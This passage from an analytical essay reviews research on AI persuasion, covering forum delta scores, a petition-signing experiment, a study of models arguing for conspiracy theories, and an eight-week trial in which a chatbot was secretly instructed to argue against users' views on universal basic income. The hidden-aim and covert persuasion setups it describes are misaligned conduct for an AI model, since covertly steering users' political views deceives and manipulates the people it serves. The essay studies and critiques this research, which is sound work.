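3. The other posters rate their view again when they are about to give a delta, or at the end of the first day if they haven't given one.
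4. A separate random group skips the first rating. If its members give deltas more often than the others, answering the first question has probably made people more reluctant to change their minds.
5. A month later, everyone rates the same view in a survey that looks unrelated, like Walter's. Posters would have to agree to disguised follow-ups when they joined.

Averaging the answers to several questions would reduce chance movements. If the ratings of posters whose beliefs have not changed vary by about 10 points, as in the earlier calculation, roughly 17 in 100 of these posters would appear to have moved at least 10 points towards their critics. Averaging three questions would cut this to about 5 in 100 if the errors were independent.

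The study wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose 600 posters get replies and 180 of them give a delta. If individual belief changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers could estimate the difference in average change between posters who gave deltas and those who didn't to within about 3.5 points, enough to tell a large difference from a trivial one.

Some posters may not know what number to give for a view they held yesterday, particularly if they join the study late. For them, researchers could use the *counterfactual format* described on Coppock's website, in which people give their opinion now and then say how they would have answered before the event. This still relies on memory, as the Debate.org votes did, but people report two opinions instead of judging the change themselves.

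The results would also show how large a shift usually earns a delta. Without that figure, researchers can't convert an award rate into points on a scale, or tell whether a model that earns a delta 17% of the time on ChangeMyView is more or less persuasive than one that moves survey participants by 13 points.

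## Whether a stated change of opinion carries over to behaviour and everyday use

Deltas and survey ratings both record what people say about their opinions, and reporting a change of opinion takes little effort. The poster who came to care about late buses may never write to the council about them. The study of posters' later Reddit activity covered only which communities they commented in. Google DeepMind's chatbots changed people's views more reliably than their actions.

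In everyday use, a chatbot can't persuade anyone about bus fares if the subject never comes up, however good its arguments are.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short conversation with an AI model could get people to act. The two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 UK adults.

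Participants rated their support for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the welfare of mother pigs, and then exchanged messages with a model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. In the control group, it discussed something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone then rated the petition again and had a chance to sign it. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign group.

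The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and 19.7 points in the 2026 one. It had less effect on donations. In 2025, participants gave the campaign group an extra 8 pence on average, out of bonuses of between 50 pence and £4. (The sums were also small when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did.)

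People in the control group had not spent the previous seven minutes discussing the petition, so drawing attention to it may explain some of the increase. A third group that read a plain request to sign would have shown how much the persuasion added.

### Whether the most convincing model gets the most signatures

An AI company probably can't use changes in people's views as a substitute for measuring whether they sign petitions, because the two effects were only weakly correlated. In the 2025 experiment, which tested five models with three kinds of instruction each, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions. In 2026, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

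These correlations compare conditions, each averaged over hundreds of participants, so they don't rule out that people whose support rose were more likely to sign. This could be true within every condition even if the conditions with the largest average shifts got no more signatures than the rest. For choosing between models, though, the comparison across conditions is the relevant one.

The trouble is that 15 points, or eight, can't rule out much. A standard approximation converts a correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of points, and converts the results back:

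| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

So the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship, or with one in the opposite direction. Each data point is also an estimate. The 2025 conditions had roughly 430 people each, and if 30% of them signed, chance would typically shift a condition's signing rate by about 2 percentage points. This noise pulls correlations towards zero. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues correctly report that they found no evidence of a correlation, but they go too far in calling the two effects "uncorrelated".

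The evidence about what people learned is more convincing. In the 2025 experiment, the conditions in which participants reported learning the most had much larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87) but no larger effects on signing (−0.15). By the same approximation, the intervals are 0.64 to 0.96 and −0.62 to 0.39, which don't overlap. The 2026 correlations were almost identical, but with only eight points their intervals overlap.

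The instructions given to the models point the same way. In 2025, telling a model to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other instructions, but the effects on signing were 12 and 13 points. In 2026, the fact-based strategy was among the best at changing views and the worst at getting signatures:

| Strategy, 2026 | Increase in signing, in points |
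|---|---|
| A free choice of all the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how they would act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the worst strategy worked well, which is what one would expect if much of the effect came from raising the subject at all.

This matters for forum scores because winning replies on ChangeMyView tend to contain material that the poster hadn't mentioned. If deltas mostly reward new information, a company that used award rates to identify its most dangerous model might be selecting for the skill that made the least difference to signatures. Nobody has tested this on the forum, but researchers could offer consenting posters a relevant petition after their thread ends and check whether those who gave a delta were more likely to sign than those who didn't.

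### Winning over opponents and mobilising supporters

The petition study also suggests that the two effects occur in different people. The conversations changed views mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. People who already care about child poverty don't need a new argument, but they may not have got round to signing a petition.

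This analysis was exploratory, though the researchers checked that the result didn't arise simply because supporters had little room to move up the scale. If the result is right, ChangeMyView can measure only part of what a political campaign would want from an AI, because commenters there try to win over opponents. A model that couldn't do this but could get many sympathisers to donate, protest or vote would earn no deltas.

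Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a different gap between belief and behaviour. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the conversations against the theory had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while the conversations in favour had little effect. People seem to have been more willing to believe the conspiracy theory than to pass it on. A measure of average belief would have missed this difference, which is important for anyone trying to predict how far a false claim would spread. (The posts weren't real, so people might behave differently with their own followers.)

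### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla examined what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot similar to the popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

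After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). It was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the normal version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

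The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, this corresponds to about 1 person in 100 moving to the side the chatbot argued for after hidden persuasion, and about 21 in 100 after the open conversation.

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden group to encounter the subject of basic income, but only a third had after five weeks. The team then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. This helped, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention of basic income. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

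### How much of the gap comes from exposure

It is tempting to conclude that hidden persuasion failed because it so rarely happened. But that explains only part of the gap. The average effect on a group is the share of people who hear the argument multiplied by the effect on those who do:

| | Share who heard the argument | Effect on them, in standard deviations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
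| Open conversation | About 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Hidden persuasion | 51% | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Hidden persuasion, if it had worked as well as the open conversation | 51% | 0.36 | 0.18 |

(The 51% is lower than the 60% who saw any mention because it counts only people for whom the chatbot argued the side it was supposed to, and adjusts for how often this happened without the instructions. The 0.068 assumes that the instructions had no effect on anyone else.)

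The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. A factor of about two arose because some people in the hidden conversations never heard the argument, and the remaining factor of about five because those who did hear it were less affected. The most likely reason for the weaker effect is that the argument was made only in passing. Sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

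Timing may also have contributed, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the hidden group might have seen their last mention weeks earlier. Among people who had discussed a suitable subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the average effect was larger, at 0.099. This comparison isn't randomised, so people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

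The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not clearly change more.

An earlier test on the same platform helps show whether the chatbot's hidden aim or the brevity of the conversations limited persuasion in the main trial. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hiding the aim evidently didn't prevent persuasion when people discussed the subject properly, and the obstacle in the main trial was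 getting them to do so.

A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue at greater length, but users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (each effect was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations). They didn't use it any less during the trial, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week.

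### A forum poster has asked for the argument

Someone who posts on ChangeMyView has chosen the subject and invited replies. The rate at which posters give awards for changing their minds is therefore much more like a measure of open conversation than of hidden persuasion. The Zurich accounts concealed who was writing, but readers would still have known that the comments were meant to change someone's mind.

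Forum scores thus measure how well an argument works on people who are already paying attention, and leave out how hard it is to get that attention, which often determines the size of a campaign's effect. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

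Suppose, using the Zurich figures, that one model persuades 18% of the people who read its replies and another persuades 2.7%. The first would change 180 minds if it reached 1,000 readers, while the second would change 2,700 if it reached 100,000. In this example, who controls a popular website matters more than the sixfold difference in award rates, which took up much of the argument about the experiment.

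Reddit hid the posts of most of the Zurich team's accounts, so the team had trouble reaching people even on a forum full of users asking for arguments. Reaching people would also be one of the main difficulties for a propagandist, but an award rate calculated only from comments that posters could see would not account for it.

### The dispute over missing effects

If AI can beat expert persuaders, one might expect to see the results by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them and concluded that they weren't there. The evidence comes mainly from the American midterm elections of November 2026 and from foreign influence operations:

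- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost badly.
- Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had produced a late swing, the Republicans should have beaten their polls.
- When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied.
- None of the five covert operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

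The advertisements are weak evidence about AI's persuasiveness. AI mostly made a familiar kind of advertisement cheaper to produce, whereas the strongest experimental results come from conversations in which the model can answer objections. The election result is even weaker evidence, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The polls would also have missed only a late change, since they would already have reflected any persuasion over the summer.

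The text messages are closer to what the experiments tested, and they show why a persuasive chatbot might have no visible effect on an election. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 17,000 reply, and all of those have a full conversation. If these conversations worked as well as the open one about basic income, about 3,570 people would change sides, or 0.36% of those texted. This assumption is generous, because people hold firmer views about parties. No one could detect a change this small in an election where the polls were wrong by four points. Some of these campaigns weren't trying to persuade voters, since CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the main purpose as hearing from more of them.

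The influence operations fit Tadepalli's case better, because their organisers were motivated and willing to lie. But OpenAI's first report describes operations from 2024 or earlier, well before the models that beat the debaters. Such operations also depend on fake accounts that few people follow, so they too could have failed because they reached too few people.

Tadepalli similarly explains that experiments give the AI a willing audience and time to write long, coherent paragraphs, while people elsewhere can stop reading. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving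 is real but limited, because a campaign still has to pay to get the voter's attention.

People who are more worried reply that a capability can exist before anybody uses it well. Linch suggests that both the experiments and real-world use may have failed to draw out everything the latest models can do. The experiments in which AI beat the debaters ended only in May 2026, so a campaign would have had six months before the midterms to build a similar system and find people willing to talk to it. A company that already had millions of users wouldn't need to find them.

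This reply is reasonable for now, but it gets weaker with each election that passes without a visible effect. If well-funded campaigns keep failing to find an audience, the lack of an audience will start to look like a permanent limit. So far, the missing effects are good evidence against claims that AI persuasion has already transformed politics, but they reveal little about how it affects people who do pay attention, which is what forum scores and survey experiments measure.

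### Whether people will start asking

The limit could also weaken if people begin to ask chatbots for political advice. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were using AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

Conversations about voting are still a tiny share of all chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the latter rate, a service with a billion conversations a month would still get 100,000 requests for a recommendation.

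Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is like a ChangeMyView poster in that both have raised the subject and want to read the answer. Results from open conversations should therefore apply to them better than results from hidden remarks. The chatbot user may be more trusting than the poster, since they expect advice rather than a debate. But people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people tend to have firmer opinions.

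### What one issue on one platform can't show

The eight-week trial is the best available evidence about hidden political persuasion in something close to everyday use, but it tested only one policy, one chatbot and one set of instructions. The choice of basic income probably made persuasion easier, because many Americans have no settled opinion on it and it connects naturally to conversations about jobs and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, so a chatbot would have had fewer chances to argue about either, and users would have been harder to persuade.

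Other design choices should have made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately gave the models mild instructions and didn't train them to be persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month beforehand, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. A company with years of a user's trust and full control over training might be more persuasive. It might also slant its chatbot's answers on hundreds of subjects a little at a time, which a survey about one policy would not detect. However, auditors comparing the answers over time would have more chances to notice the slant.

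An effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations could matter if it applied to an entire electorate in a close race. Whether it would is uncertain from the trial, because the estimate for the $1,500 question ranged from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one. The trial also didn't measure whether anyone acted differently. The petition study did, but its participants were paid and the task took only a few minutes of effort, and signing a petition is very different from changing one's vote or refusing a vaccine.

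The biggest uncertainty is about subjects other than politics. The chatbot in the trial had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, and usually didn't get one. The chatbots with hidden incentives in the advice experiments didn't have this problem, because someone who asks which fitness tracker to buy has already raised the subject.
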